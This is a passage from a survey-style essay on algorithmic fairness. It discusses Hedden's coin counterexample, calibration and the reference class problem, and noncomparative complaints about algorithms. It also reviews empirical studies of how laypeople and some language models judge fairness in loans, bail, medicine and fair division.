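To establish the second premise, Hedden puts 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125 in room A, and 10 with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4 in room B. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

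| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all fail because most coins in room A have biases far from 0.5 and are easy to predict, while all the coins in room B have biases close to 0.5. The base rates are the same in both rooms, so the failure doesn't come from unequal base rates, as it does in the impossibility results.

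The third premise is true by the definition of "necessary". The first is hard to deny, though someone might object that the method is fair only because its predictions have no consequences. Hedden answers that we could pay people according to the predictions about them and their results, and still nobody would be worse off because of their room.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, are less sure. They think the case would start to seem unfair if people played repeatedly under the same conditions, with benefits and burdens attached. Suppose everyone wrongly predicted to get heads pays £10 each time. Over many rounds, the people in room B would pay more than the people in room A. They could reasonably object to the game, or to keeping the same coins for every round. But their complaint wouldn't be about the predictions, which would be the same if they changed rooms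 and took their coins with them.

### Whether rooms are like races

Hedden admits that rooms differ from races. Nobody has oppressed people for sitting in room B, and the room doesn't affect how a coin lands, whereas race affects how people live and which facts about them are available to a tool. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

A criterion that isn't necessary everywhere might still matter where there is injustice. Lazar and Stone propose, for example, that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged groups. The coins are not a counterexample to this principle, because nobody could improve the predictions for either room. But if software that monitors online exams works worse for students with darker skin, partly because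 camera makers treated lighter skin as normal, the difference is avoidable and has an unjust cause.

Applying the principle takes more judgement than comparing two rates, because someone has to decide which groups are disadvantaged and how large a decline is disproportionate. But it identifies the unequal performance that people have most reason to resent, and it allows the kind in room B.

The second premise also covers only the criteria on Hedden's list. The philosopher Benjamin Eva has since proposed another, base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match differences between their base rates. The average score is 0.5 in both rooms, so the method passes. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that the new criterion is strictly weaker than calibration, so the coin example could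 never refute it, and that it conflicts with equalised odds, again except in trivial cases.

Eva thinks fairness requires base rate tracking but not calibration, and supports this with the example of an imaginary tool that scores drivers by their credit records.

| Driver | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
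| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average accident rate and the same average score. The tool isn't calibrated by age, because young drivers with a score of 5% have more accidents than old drivers with that score, while the reverse is true at 10%. Eva says the tool is fair to both age groups because these errors cancel out. But a young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of a young driver with good credit, although credit makes no difference to young people's accidents. The philosopher Lily Hu considers this unfair to the young, and underestimating other young drivers' risk doesn't seem to make up for it.

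Eva also holds that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Most people think this is fair, and are more suspicious of extra checks for high-risk passengers. Eva could answer that scanning everyone is a decision, not a prediction, since an airport could predict each passenger's risk accurately and still scan everybody. This answer keeps base rate tracking as a standard for predictions, but fair treatment would then sometimes require us to ignore accurate predictions.

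Fabian Beigang suggests keeping both predictive parity and equalised odds, but applying them only to people who match in everything but group membership. This would explain why the coin example involves no unfairness. If each room also contained ten people with 0.7 coins, we would compare the ten in one room with the ten in the other, and their error rates would be equal on average. With real people, we first have to decide what counts as a match, which is much harder for race and sex than for rooms.

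### Whether calibrated scores mean the same for everyone

Hedden doesn't reject calibration, since without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration can't prevent this, because everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, a tool gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a score of 8 out of 10. The tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex.

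| Group that Emily belongs to | Share of people scoring 8 who have the trait |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Emily's score could mean a risk of 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group we put her in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It doesn't arise in Hedden's rooms, because each coin's label gives the chance directly. In real life, only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because we can always group together the people an imperfect predictor got wrong.

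Finding the right group for each person wouldn't help either. If we knew that Emily's risk was 70%, the rate for white women aged 20, we could use that number and wouldn't need calibration to trust her score.

A defender of calibration might say that it was only meant to hold for groups. Hu thinks this would be little comfort to Emily, who has to live with a decision about her own case. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a real problem, because we can choose a method that is calibrated for whichever groups interest us. That is sensible advice for a designer, but the designer still needs a reason to choose groups by race rather than shoe size, and calibration doesn't supply one.

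*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* goes further and denies that calibration is necessary for fairness. It argues that we don't conclude an ordinary hiring process is unfairly biased just because it isn't calibrated, and that we should treat algorithms the same way. For example, a manager's rating of "strong candidate" might predict success slightly better for men than for women without anyone thinking her unfair. But that may only be because nobody has checked, and the women might well object if somebody did.

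Hu still sees some value in calibration. If a tool's scores are badly calibrated for one race, that is a good reason to suspect that its designers fitted it to another race. But poor calibration is then only a clue that something may have gone wrong, just as a violation of any of the other criteria is.

### Unequal errors as evidence of unequal concern

Hellman thinks that calibration and predictive parity concern what we should believe about a person, while fairness is usually about what we should do. She prefers the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A court that sets a threshold must decide how much worse it is to jail someone harmless than to release someone dangerous, and it should weigh these errors the same way for every group. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of about 1.6 for black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%), so it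 looks as if somebody was more willing to make harmful mistakes about black defendants.

Hellman says this is a reason to suspect unfairness but doesn't amount to it. The ratio also depends on base rates, so it can differ between groups even when the court weighs errors identically. The imaginary court tool with base rates of 50% and 20% had ratios of 1 and 0.25, although its flags were equally reliable in both groups. Hedden's coins have ratios of 3 and 1 even with equal base rates and one threshold for everyone. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason to look for a cause, such as biased data or the effects of an earlier injustice.

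Her preferred remedy is better prediction, even if it requires using race. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. A tool that uses a defendant's race could then count unstable housing only for white defendants. This treats the two groups differently, but it could keep black defendants from being flagged for something that doesn't predict whether they will reoffend.

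Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) also treat an unequal ratio as prima facie evidence, but they differ on what it is evidence of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that fairness requires whoever uses the tool to care equally about each group. On this view, two courts could use identical tools with identical error rates and only one be unfair. If one court looked hard for a better tool and the other didn't bother because most of the people in jail were black, the second would deserve the resentment. This fits the everyday sense of unfairness as something people do to each other, but it makes unfairness difficult to prove from a confusion matrix.

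Robert Long argues that we should give equal weight to the risk and cost of errors for each group, which can require different thresholds. Suppose that a court detains people when the expected harm of releasing them is greater than the expected harm of detaining them. If *F* is the cost of wrongly detaining someone and *M* is the cost of wrongly releasing someone, the court should detain people whose probability of reoffending is above

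*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If members of one group usually lose their jobs when detained, so that *F* is twice *M* for them, their threshold should be two-thirds. The court would then flag fewer of them, and its error rates would probably differ between groups because it gave everyone's losses equal weight.

Long therefore rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. People whom the court wrongly detains can complain about the mistake. But he denies that a higher false positive rate in their group shows that the court put them at greater risk because of their group.

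David Gray Grant, who defends equalised odds, gives the best reason to disagree. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who would certainly repay a loan may have no way to show it, because most available facts make her look like her neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". In Hedden's rooms, people with 0.6 coins that land tails can't show this in advance either, but they got their coins by chance. If a borrower lacks evidence because banks refused to lend to her parents, she has a grievance that the people in room B don't. But her grievance depends on this history, which the unequal error rates alone don't reveal.

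### Complaints that involve no comparison

All these arguments are about comparisons between groups. People also complain about algorithms without comparing themselves with anyone, as Feinberg would expect. In US constitutional law, most comparative complaints fall under equal protection, and many of the others fall under due process.

The simplest complaint about a tool is that it is inaccurate, but an inaccurate tool can still satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds. If a court tossed a coin for each defendant and flagged those who got heads, it would on average flag half of the reoffenders and half of everyone else in every group, so it would meet both criteria whatever the base rates are. Piller's lecturer who marks essays by throwing dice is an equivalent case. Calibration does better here because it compares scores with what actually happened. Hedden notes that calibration combines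 an accuracy requirement with a fairness requirement, and that fairness may need only the weaker version that Chouldechova uses.

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, give accuracy a larger role. They argue that a model can't be unfair by itself, because it doesn't do anything to anyone, but that decisions based on it can be unfair if its estimates for individuals are wrong. This can happen even when race and sex aren't involved. Suppose several people called Jamila in a bank's records happened to default, and the bank's tool learns to reject anyone with that name. A reliable borrower called Jamila would have good reason to complain, but a comparison of error rates between races or sexes might never reveal the problem. We could compare error rates for Jamilas and everyone else, but only if we already suspected that the name affected the tool's decisions.

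Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman don't think that an arbitrary rejection by one bank is a moral problem in itself. They become concerned when every bank uses the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, because Jamila then can't borrow from anyone. Their view seems too generous to the first bank, which has turned her down for no good reason. But they are right that the harm is much greater when she has nowhere else to go.

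A second complaint is that people are judged by statistics about other people. Calibration within groups can require this. If each person holds a coin, and we know only that the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and those in room B have a 0.3 chance, the only calibrated method is to score people by their room. Hedden accepts this, and would rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration. Most people would be appalled if a court scored every defendant by the base rate for his or her race, yet those scores would be perfectly calibrated within races.

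We can't avoid statistical predictions altogether, since human judges also rely on experience of other cases. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen argues that the right to be "treated as an individual" is compatible with such predictions if citizens can anticipate which facts the authorities will use and can act to keep those facts from applying to them. The right also rules out unchosen traits as evidence of lawbreaking. By this standard, a tool might be allowed to use a defendant's own convictions, but not his father's. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) suggests asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustices. Camera footage of a crime passes this test, but predictions about where crime will happen may not, because they may depend on a history of injustice.

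No parity criterion could reveal this kind of difference. If the tool that uses the defendant's convictions and the one that uses his father's flagged exactly the same people, they would have the same confusion matrix. Only someone who looked at the inputs would know that one of them penalizes defendants for their fathers' convictions.

Others object that no human made the decision. Linda Eggert (2025) points out that moral duties don't constrain machines, and that machines lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. A judge who jails a single parent can at least understand what this will mean for the children. But judges can be less fair than the tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a study by Alex Albright in which judges who could depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation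 when the defendant was black.

If the complaint is that people make fewer mistakes, we can compare their errors with the machine's. But Eggert's complaint would remain even if the machine were more accurate. Parity criteria can't capture it, because a judge and a program with the same outputs would always get the same result.

The last complaint is about getting no explanation. An explanation can help people find and correct mistakes, as Leventhal's rule of correctability requires. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people also need to know in advance how others will decide about them, so that they can choose how to act. Some philosophers add that we owe people reasons out of respect, even when the decision was right and nothing can change it. A borrower who learns that the bank rejected her because of an unpaid bill could pay it or prove that it wasn't hers, and even if she can do neither, she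 knows where she stands. Parity criteria can't detect a missing explanation either, because a secret tool and a public one can have identical error rates. Critics reply that human minds are hard to explain too, but that may be a reason to demand better explanations from both people and algorithms.

### Fairness as equal concession or respect

If the formal criteria miss this much, we might want a different definition of fairness. Van Nood and Yeomans take theirs from the philosopher Christopher McMahon. When people cooperate, each would prefer a somewhat different arrangement, so most have to concede something. The arrangement is fair when everyone has conceded about the same amount, as each of them sees it. People work towards this by removing the disparities they notice, and they never finish because circumstances change.

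This definition allows for many kinds of complaint, including complaints about history and about who set the rules. It doesn't depend on a neutral standpoint, which van Nood and Yeomans doubt that anyone has. It works best when people want something from each other, as borrowers and banks do. It is harder to apply to a defendant who spends a month in jail after being wrongly flagged. The public has perhaps given up a little safety by releasing other people, but it is unclear how to compare the two concessions, and the defendant never agreed to cooperate.

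Other philosophers base fairness on respect for people, both as persons and as particular individuals. In their view, fairness includes fair opportunities, fair relationships and an equal right to justification. This view directly accounts for the demand for an explanation, and it explains what was wrong with scoring defendants by race. But we could no longer calculate whether a tool is fair. Somebody would have to judge whether the bank's explanation was good enough, just as somebody has to judge whether a teacher treated a pupil reasonably.

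### Whether we can separate race and sex from everything else

Formal criteria usually represent race or sex as a label in the data. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that this misrepresents what race and sex are. Suppose a tool has no data on anyone's sex but predicts that people with maths degrees will make good programmers. Parents and teachers steer boys towards maths and girls away from it. If being male in such a society partly means being expected to study maths, the tool uses sex when it uses maths degrees.

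The argument is most damaging to criteria that compare people who differ only in race or sex. Suppose a bank rejects a black applicant and accepts a white one with a higher income. If income is separate from race, the two aren't a match and the bank may have done nothing wrong. But if being poorer because of discrimination is part of what it is to be black in that society, then comparing only people with equal incomes leaves out some of what we wanted to study. Beigang's matched pairs and counterfactual fairness both require us to decide first whether income is separate from race in this sense. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make the related point that algorithms have too crude a model of which cases are relevantly similar where there is structural injustice.

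Naftali Weinberger replies that we can study the signals of race and sex instead. The German survey on fair pay did this, in effect, by varying the employee's sex in written descriptions. This works well when a person reacts to a name or a face, but less well for the programming tool, which responds only to the maths degree. To apply Weinberger's method, we would have to decide whether the degree is a signal of sex or a qualification, and it is plausibly both.

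Bothmann and colleagues imagine a world in which protected attributes have no effects, and would base decisions on what a person's chances would be there. But ethnicity is never the only cause of someone's education or address, so they think a society has to make a political choice about which effects of ethnicity to take responsibility for and remove.

Some statistics based on labels can still help us judge fairness between real groups. ProPublica, for example, counted how many black and white defendants had been flagged and not arrested again. That count is informative even if we can't separate race from poverty, and whichever theory of race we accept. The theory matters when we try to explain why the numbers differ and decide who should be held responsible.

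### Whether the impossibility results are about fairness

The impossibility theorems prove that certain statistics can't all be equal at once. Ben Green and Lily Hu wrote in 2018 that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Narayanan (2025) similarly argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people. He thinks that assessing the harm requires looking at the organisations that use the algorithm.

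No theorem about rates can prove that fair treatment is impossible. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that fairness requires both of the conflicting criteria, and Hedden's coin example gives good reason to doubt that it requires either equalised odds or predictive parity. A court can also change what a flag leads to. If it used the flags to offer people drug treatment or help with finding a job, a false flag would do little harm, and a group with more false flags might be better off. The statistics would still conflict, but hardly anyone would call the result unfair.

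The best answer to Green and Hu is that the theorems still limit what a court can do for people as long as it jails those it flags. The court with the imaginary tool could make its false positive rates equal by flagging more harmless people in group 2, by missing more reoffenders in group 1, or by finding a more accurate tool. Without a more accurate tool, either change will leave somebody worse off, and the court will owe that person a reason, whether or not we call the original difference in rates unfair.

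## Whether people's judgements match the formal criteria

A court that can't satisfy every criterion has to decide which one to violate, and it could start by asking people which matters most to them. In the late 2010s, computer scientists ran several experiments to test whether laypeople's judgements match any of the formal criteria. Their early results seemed to contradict each other.

### Splitting a loan

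Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, recruited 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs. Participants read about a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each wanted all of it. The applicants differed only in how reliably they repaid loans. Each participant saw one of four pairs of repayment rates: 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%.

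Participants rated three ways of dividing the money on a scale from 1 ("not fair at all") to 9 ("completely fair"). The officer could give everything to the more reliable applicant, give each $25,000, or divide the money in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional shares are about $31,800 and $18,200. Participants thought the proportional division fairer than the equal one for all four pairs. They thought it fairer than giving everything to the more reliable applicant only for the two pairs with the closest rates.

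Saxena and colleagues call the proportional division "calibrated fairness", but it is closer to Adams's equity rule, with repayment rates in place of work. Calibration within groups is a different idea, which concerns whether scores match actual outcomes. Another definition they tested requires only that a worse applicant never get more than a better one. All three divisions satisfy that rule, so people who believed nothing more should have rated them about equally, but participants rated them differently.

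In a second experiment, 1,800 participants also saw the applicants' races. They again tended to favour the proportional division. But when one applicant was much more reliable (90% to 10%, or 100% to 20%), they rated giving him all the money above an equal split only if he was black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this result as some support for affirmative action. Under all three of their definitions, race is irrelevant once the repayment rates are known, so participants were apparently considering something the definitions leave out.

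### Choosing the more discriminatory algorithm

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found strong support for demographic parity instead. They had 100 people on Mechanical Turk judge predictions of crime and 100 judge predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people of different races and sexes, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why.

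A simpler question of this kind might involve five women, three of whom reoffend, and five men, one of whom does.

| | Women flagged | Men flagged | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 woman | 1 man |
| Algorithm 2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | None | 1 woman and 1 man |

Both algorithms make two mistakes. Someone who cares about demographic parity will choose Algorithm 2 as more discriminatory, because it flags twice as many women as men. Someone who wants equal false negative rates will choose Algorithm 1 instead, because it misses a third of the women who reoffend and none of the men.

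One such answer is weak evidence of what a person considers fair, so each participant answered up to 20 questions. A program used the earlier answers to pick each new question from 9,262 possibilities, and estimated which of four criteria best explained the person's choices. The criteria were demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. Demographic parity fitted 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other criterion fitted more than 4%. The researchers had expected people to want equal error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

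Srivastava and colleagues also tried a version that calculated the disparities for participants and listed them in a menu. In this version, demographic parity fitted the judgements of 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario and 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. They take this as confirmation, although nine is less than half. When they replaced demographic parity with two other criteria and recruited new participants, the judgements of about half of them fitted none of the criteria.

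### Why the two experiments disagree

Participants in the two experiments had different information. In the first loan experiment, they knew each applicant's repayment rate but nothing about groups, so they couldn't have applied demographic parity. In the crime experiment, they saw each person's race and sex but no criminal record or other fact that might justify a prediction. The decisions also differed, because the loan money could be split in any ratio, while the algorithm could only flag a person or not. The results are compatible because someone could want loans to follow repayment rates and still object when an algorithm flags mostly black women.

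The wording and display probably mattered too. The word "discriminatory" prompts people to compare groups more than "fair" does. Participants could check for demographic parity by counting predictions, but to compare error rates they also had to match each prediction with what happened. A hurried participant who ignored the outcomes would therefore look like a supporter of demographic parity. One participant gave a typical explanation, that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". Another wondered, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

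The stakes seem a less likely explanation. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose between three algorithms. One was 94% accurate overall, but 99% accurate for men and 89% for women. Another was 86% accurate for both, and the third fell in between. People gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the algorithm predicted skin cancer rather than the severity of flu, or helped set prison sentences rather than bail. Higher stakes should therefore have made equality less popular in the crime and cancer scenarios, not more. But the main experiment couldn't show this effect, because its two algorithms were always equally accurate.

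### Trade-offs in bail decisions

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, made the conflict between criteria explicit. They told 502 people on Mechanical Turk that a city was considering a program to decide who gets bail. Each participant compared two programs with opposite faults. In one comparison, the first program was 61% accurate for both black and white defendants, but mistakenly denied bail to 45% of one race and 24% of the other. The second mistakenly denied bail to 35% of each race, but was 79% accurate for one and 53% for the other. Some of the figures came from ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, and the researchers made up the rest.

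Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, which puts them closer to ProPublica than to Northpointe. They also tended to call a program biased if it granted bail to both races equally often but had a higher false positive rate for black defendants. This counts against the idea that people simply want demographic parity. But every option had some strong supporters. The only program that participants overwhelmingly called fair didn't use race and granted bail to more black defendants than white ones.

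Some participants thought a program was unbiased but still not fair, in some cases because its false positive rate was high for both races. In Feinberg's terms, that complaint is noncomparative. For most of the trade-offs, participants preferred a human judge to either program. They said a judge is accountable, can reason about ethics and can consider each case individually.

### Which facts people think a court may use

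People also object to what goes into a prediction. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. Participants rated how far they agreed that it was fair to use each kind to decide whether to release a defendant on bail. The table gives the results for the 196 participants from Mechanical Turk. The other 380, a more representative sample, ranked the kinds of information similarly but agreed with each other less.

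| Information about the defendant | Share who thought it fair to use |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

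These inputs don't include race or sex, but more than half of the participants thought it unfair to use five of them. In a pilot survey, 74% of answers cited an input's relevance or irrelevance as a reason. People also often mentioned whether an input could be measured reliably and whether it caused defendants to break their bail conditions. These complaints are mostly about unreasonable rather than unequal treatment.

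In the main survey, participants also rated each input on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy and whether people can change it by choice. A single statistical model used these ratings to predict whether someone would call an input fair, and was right about 88% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly reason alike about fairness but disagree about the facts, particularly about what causes what. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes. But people may also call an input irrelevant because they already think it unfair. Asking about fairness hardly changed the overall pattern of the other ratings, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out for individuals.

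Not all the disagreement is about facts. In a follow-up, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that people's political views and personal experience of bail decisions also affected which inputs they thought fair.

### When groups differ in risk

Suppose a hospital knows every patient's exact risk of cancer and flags everyone whose risk is over 50%. In group 1, 50 people have a risk of 60% and 50 have a risk of 10%. In group 2, 20 people have a risk of 60% and 80 have a risk of 10%.

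| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with cancer | 35 | 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Healthy people not flagged | 45 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |

The hospital treats people with the same risk identically, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group 1. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because error rates are averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold (the margin).

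Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked whether people still want parity when groups differ. Participants answered 28 questions about programs that detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a program trained only on data from Race A was 88% accurate, one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three programs trained on both races:

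- one that was 88% accurate for both races
- one that was 83% accurate for both races
- one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate programs were equally accurate, participants thought equal accuracy was fairer. When they differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the unequal program the highest average rating. Its rating was clearly higher than that of the 83% compromise, but its lead over the program with 88% for everyone was less certain.

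This is a strange preference, because 88% for everyone is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The participants seem to have been unenthusiastic about levelling up, even though it avoids the levelling down that worries philosophers. Tong and colleagues suggest that people took the separate programs as a starting point and judged changes against them. Participants who knew about machine learning may also have doubted that anyone could build the better program.

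The reason for the gap also mattered. Participants showed no clear preference among the three options when the program for Race A was more accurate and had more data, but they tended to rate the unequal program as fairest when the one for Race A was less accurate despite having more data. They were apparently more willing to accept a gap if Race A's cancers were harder to detect than if nobody had collected enough data on Race B.

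The study doesn't show how people would judge the hospital in the first example, because it varied accuracy rather than risk. Tong and colleagues thought that differences in risk might confuse participants, but accuracy is a poor substitute for risk. A program that never predicts cancer is 95% accurate in a group where 5% have cancer, and 80% accurate in a group where 20% do. So although participants accepted less accurate predictions for one group, they might not accept more false alarms for a group at higher risk.

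The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn groups about data science, and 52 of the 85 people whose answers they kept rated their own knowledge of machine learning as above average. Another 295 people started the survey but didn't finish it or failed the checks on their answers.

### Seeing only one's neighbours

These participants saw figures for whole groups, but people outside an experiment mostly know what happened to their friends and colleagues. Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, uses a mathematical model to explore what follows. In the model, a person perceives a decision as fair if her own outcome is at least as good as the average among the people she knows:

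average outcome of her neighbours ≤ her own outcome

Suppose a bank lends to two of the four people in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. In group 1 everybody knows everybody else, so both rejected people know someone who got a loan and feel unfairly treated. In group 2 the two borrowers know only each other, and the two rejected people know only each other, so nobody feels unfairly treated, even though the bank treated the groups equally. Stouffer explained the satisfied military policemen in much the same way.

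Charpentier argues that such gaps grow as people associate more with their own group, but in his own derivation the main effect of this separation disappears when the two groups have the same average outcome. A gap can still arise if outcomes are related to how many people someone knows. For example, if well-connected people get better loans, many others will see their success and overestimate how well borrowers usually do.

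Charpentier's simulations don't isolate this effect either. As he describes them, they draw the main component of people's outcomes from distributions that average about 0.67 in one group and 0.33 in the other. With the weight he gives it, this component creates a difference of about 0.23 between the groups, although he describes the overall gap as close to zero.

Perceived fairness is also very simple in the model. If everyone could see the whole network, everyone with a loan would call the bank fair and everyone without one would call it unfair. Real people often accept that a neighbour with a better repayment record should get a loan when they don't. Charpentier has no survey data, so the model shows how perceptions might diverge from group statistics, not how often they do.

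### People and language models on fair division

People can also judge their own share against formal criteria from fair division, a branch of economics. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 people's judgements with those of seven language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In each question, four pirates divide ten items. In one question, you value the whole treasure at $236 and receive a trophy and a jacket, which you value at $73.

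Your share is *proportional* because it is worth at least $59, a quarter of the total. Suppose another pirate has the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which are worth $101 to you. The division isn't *envy-free*, because you would rather have his share. But it may be *envy-free up to one good*, a weaker criterion which requires that, for each pirate you envy, removing one item from his share would end your envy. Without the diamond, this pirate's share would be worth $63 to you. Researchers use such weaker criteria because often no division of whole items is envy-free. For example, if four pirates find a single diamond, the three who don't get it will envy the one who does.

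When they could see everyone's share, people and models both accepted envy-free divisions most often, then proportional ones, then those that met only weaker criteria. People accepted this last kind about half the time, but most models accepted it much less often, and the advanced reasoning models almost never did. The models' answers matched those of individual people between 55% and 67% of the time. Larger models didn't match people more closely. Phi-4, a small model, matched them best, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest in the study, matched them 61% of the time. No model could have matched everyone, since people gave different answers to the same question.

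Training two of the models on the human answers helped little. Phi-4 improved on some questions by copying the most common answer, and the other model became much less accurate on questions about swapping. People sometimes gave up a better share to help another pirate, which most of the models never did. A company that used these models to represent people in a negotiation might therefore turn down deals its clients would have accepted.

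People's answers depended heavily on the question. When people were asked whether their share was acceptable, 73% of the answers were yes. When they were asked whether they wanted to keep their share or swap it with another pirate's, they kept it only 31% of the time. Han and colleagues count keeping a share as judging it fair, but someone can think her share is fair and still want a better one, so the swap question probably measures self-interest as well as fairness. The study also left out need and merit, so it can't show whether people would give more to a pirate who had done all the digging.

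### How context and self-interest change the answer

Across the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, people did not prefer the same criterion in every context. Some participants wanted equal shares, some wanted shares that reflected what people had put in, and many changed their view depending on the task. In one study, students asked to choose an algorithm for allocating coursework topics couldn't agree on any. But in a later study using the same loan scenario as Saxena and colleagues, people again preferred the proportional division.

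Fourteen of the studies compared human decisions with algorithmic ones, also with mixed results. In one survey, 54% of people expected a computer to make the fairer decision and 33% expected a human to. In several other studies, people thought human decisions were fairer, particularly in hiring and criminal justice, mainly because they believed algorithms ignore context. In an American experiment on policing, black participants rated automated decisions as fairer only when black people were poorly represented among the human decision-makers.

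Two studies in the review found that people think an algorithm is fairer when it decides in their favour. In one, this was true of people with less education, while more educated people gave about the same ratings whether they benefited or not. This is a problem for anyone who measures fairness by surveying users. A lender that surveyed only its borrowers would miss the people it had rejected, who would probably rate its algorithm as less fair.

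The review is also geographically narrow. Of its 39 studies, 23 took place in the United States alone, and only one each in China and South Korea. Given how differently Chinese and Norwegian people judged inequality caused by a lottery, Americans' views about bail algorithms may not hold elsewhere.

### Whether people understand the criteria

One objection to these experiments is that laypeople don't understand what they are judging. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) tested this in surveys of 147 and 349 people, very few of whom considered themselves machine learning experts. According to Starke and colleagues, people who understood a criterion were more likely to reject it. The smaller survey tested understanding of demographic parity, so demographic parity may be popular in other experiments partly because some people haven't noticed that it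 can rule out a tool that makes no mistakes.

Researchers have also avoided criteria that are hard to explain, which is why Harrison and colleagues left out equalised odds and Tong and colleagues left out differences in risk. We therefore know least about how people judge the cases that computer scientists disagree about most. Information can also change people's minds. The review describes a study in which people disliked the use of race and sex in bail predictions, but became much more willing to accept it when they learned that it could improve outcomes for minorities.

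The objection applies more to some experiments than to others. People don't need statistics to say whether a court should consider a defendant's school grades, and a defendant who would have turned up for trial can complain about being jailed without knowing what a false positive rate is. The objection is much stronger against experiments that infer a mathematical criterion from people's choices, because participants may have used a simpler rule that happened to give the same answers.

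### Whether a majority can settle what is fair

People who fully understand a criterion may still be wrong about whether it is fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that researchers in this field call their work descriptive but assume that people judge fairness well enough for their judgements to be used to test the mathematics. That assumption is risky, because a pay algorithm designed to match the ratings in the German survey would have paid women about 8% less than equally qualified men.

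*The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2023) argues that fair solutions should take account of how people perceive and judge outcomes. One good practical reason is that well-qualified applicants who think a hiring algorithm is unfair may not apply, whether or not they are right. Another is that people who have to live with an algorithm's decisions have a claim to be heard about it, as residents do about a motorway near their homes. However, neither reason shows that the majority's judgement is correct.

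Anyone testing a definition of fairness has to rely on some judgements about cases. Hedden's argument against the parity criteria works only if we agree that his predictions about coins are fair. Philosophers also give reasons for their judgements and change the example to see whether the reasons still hold. Most of these experiments recorded people's first answers to an unfamiliar problem, and few gave them a chance to hear objections or change their minds.

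## What the gap means for measuring fairness in machine learning

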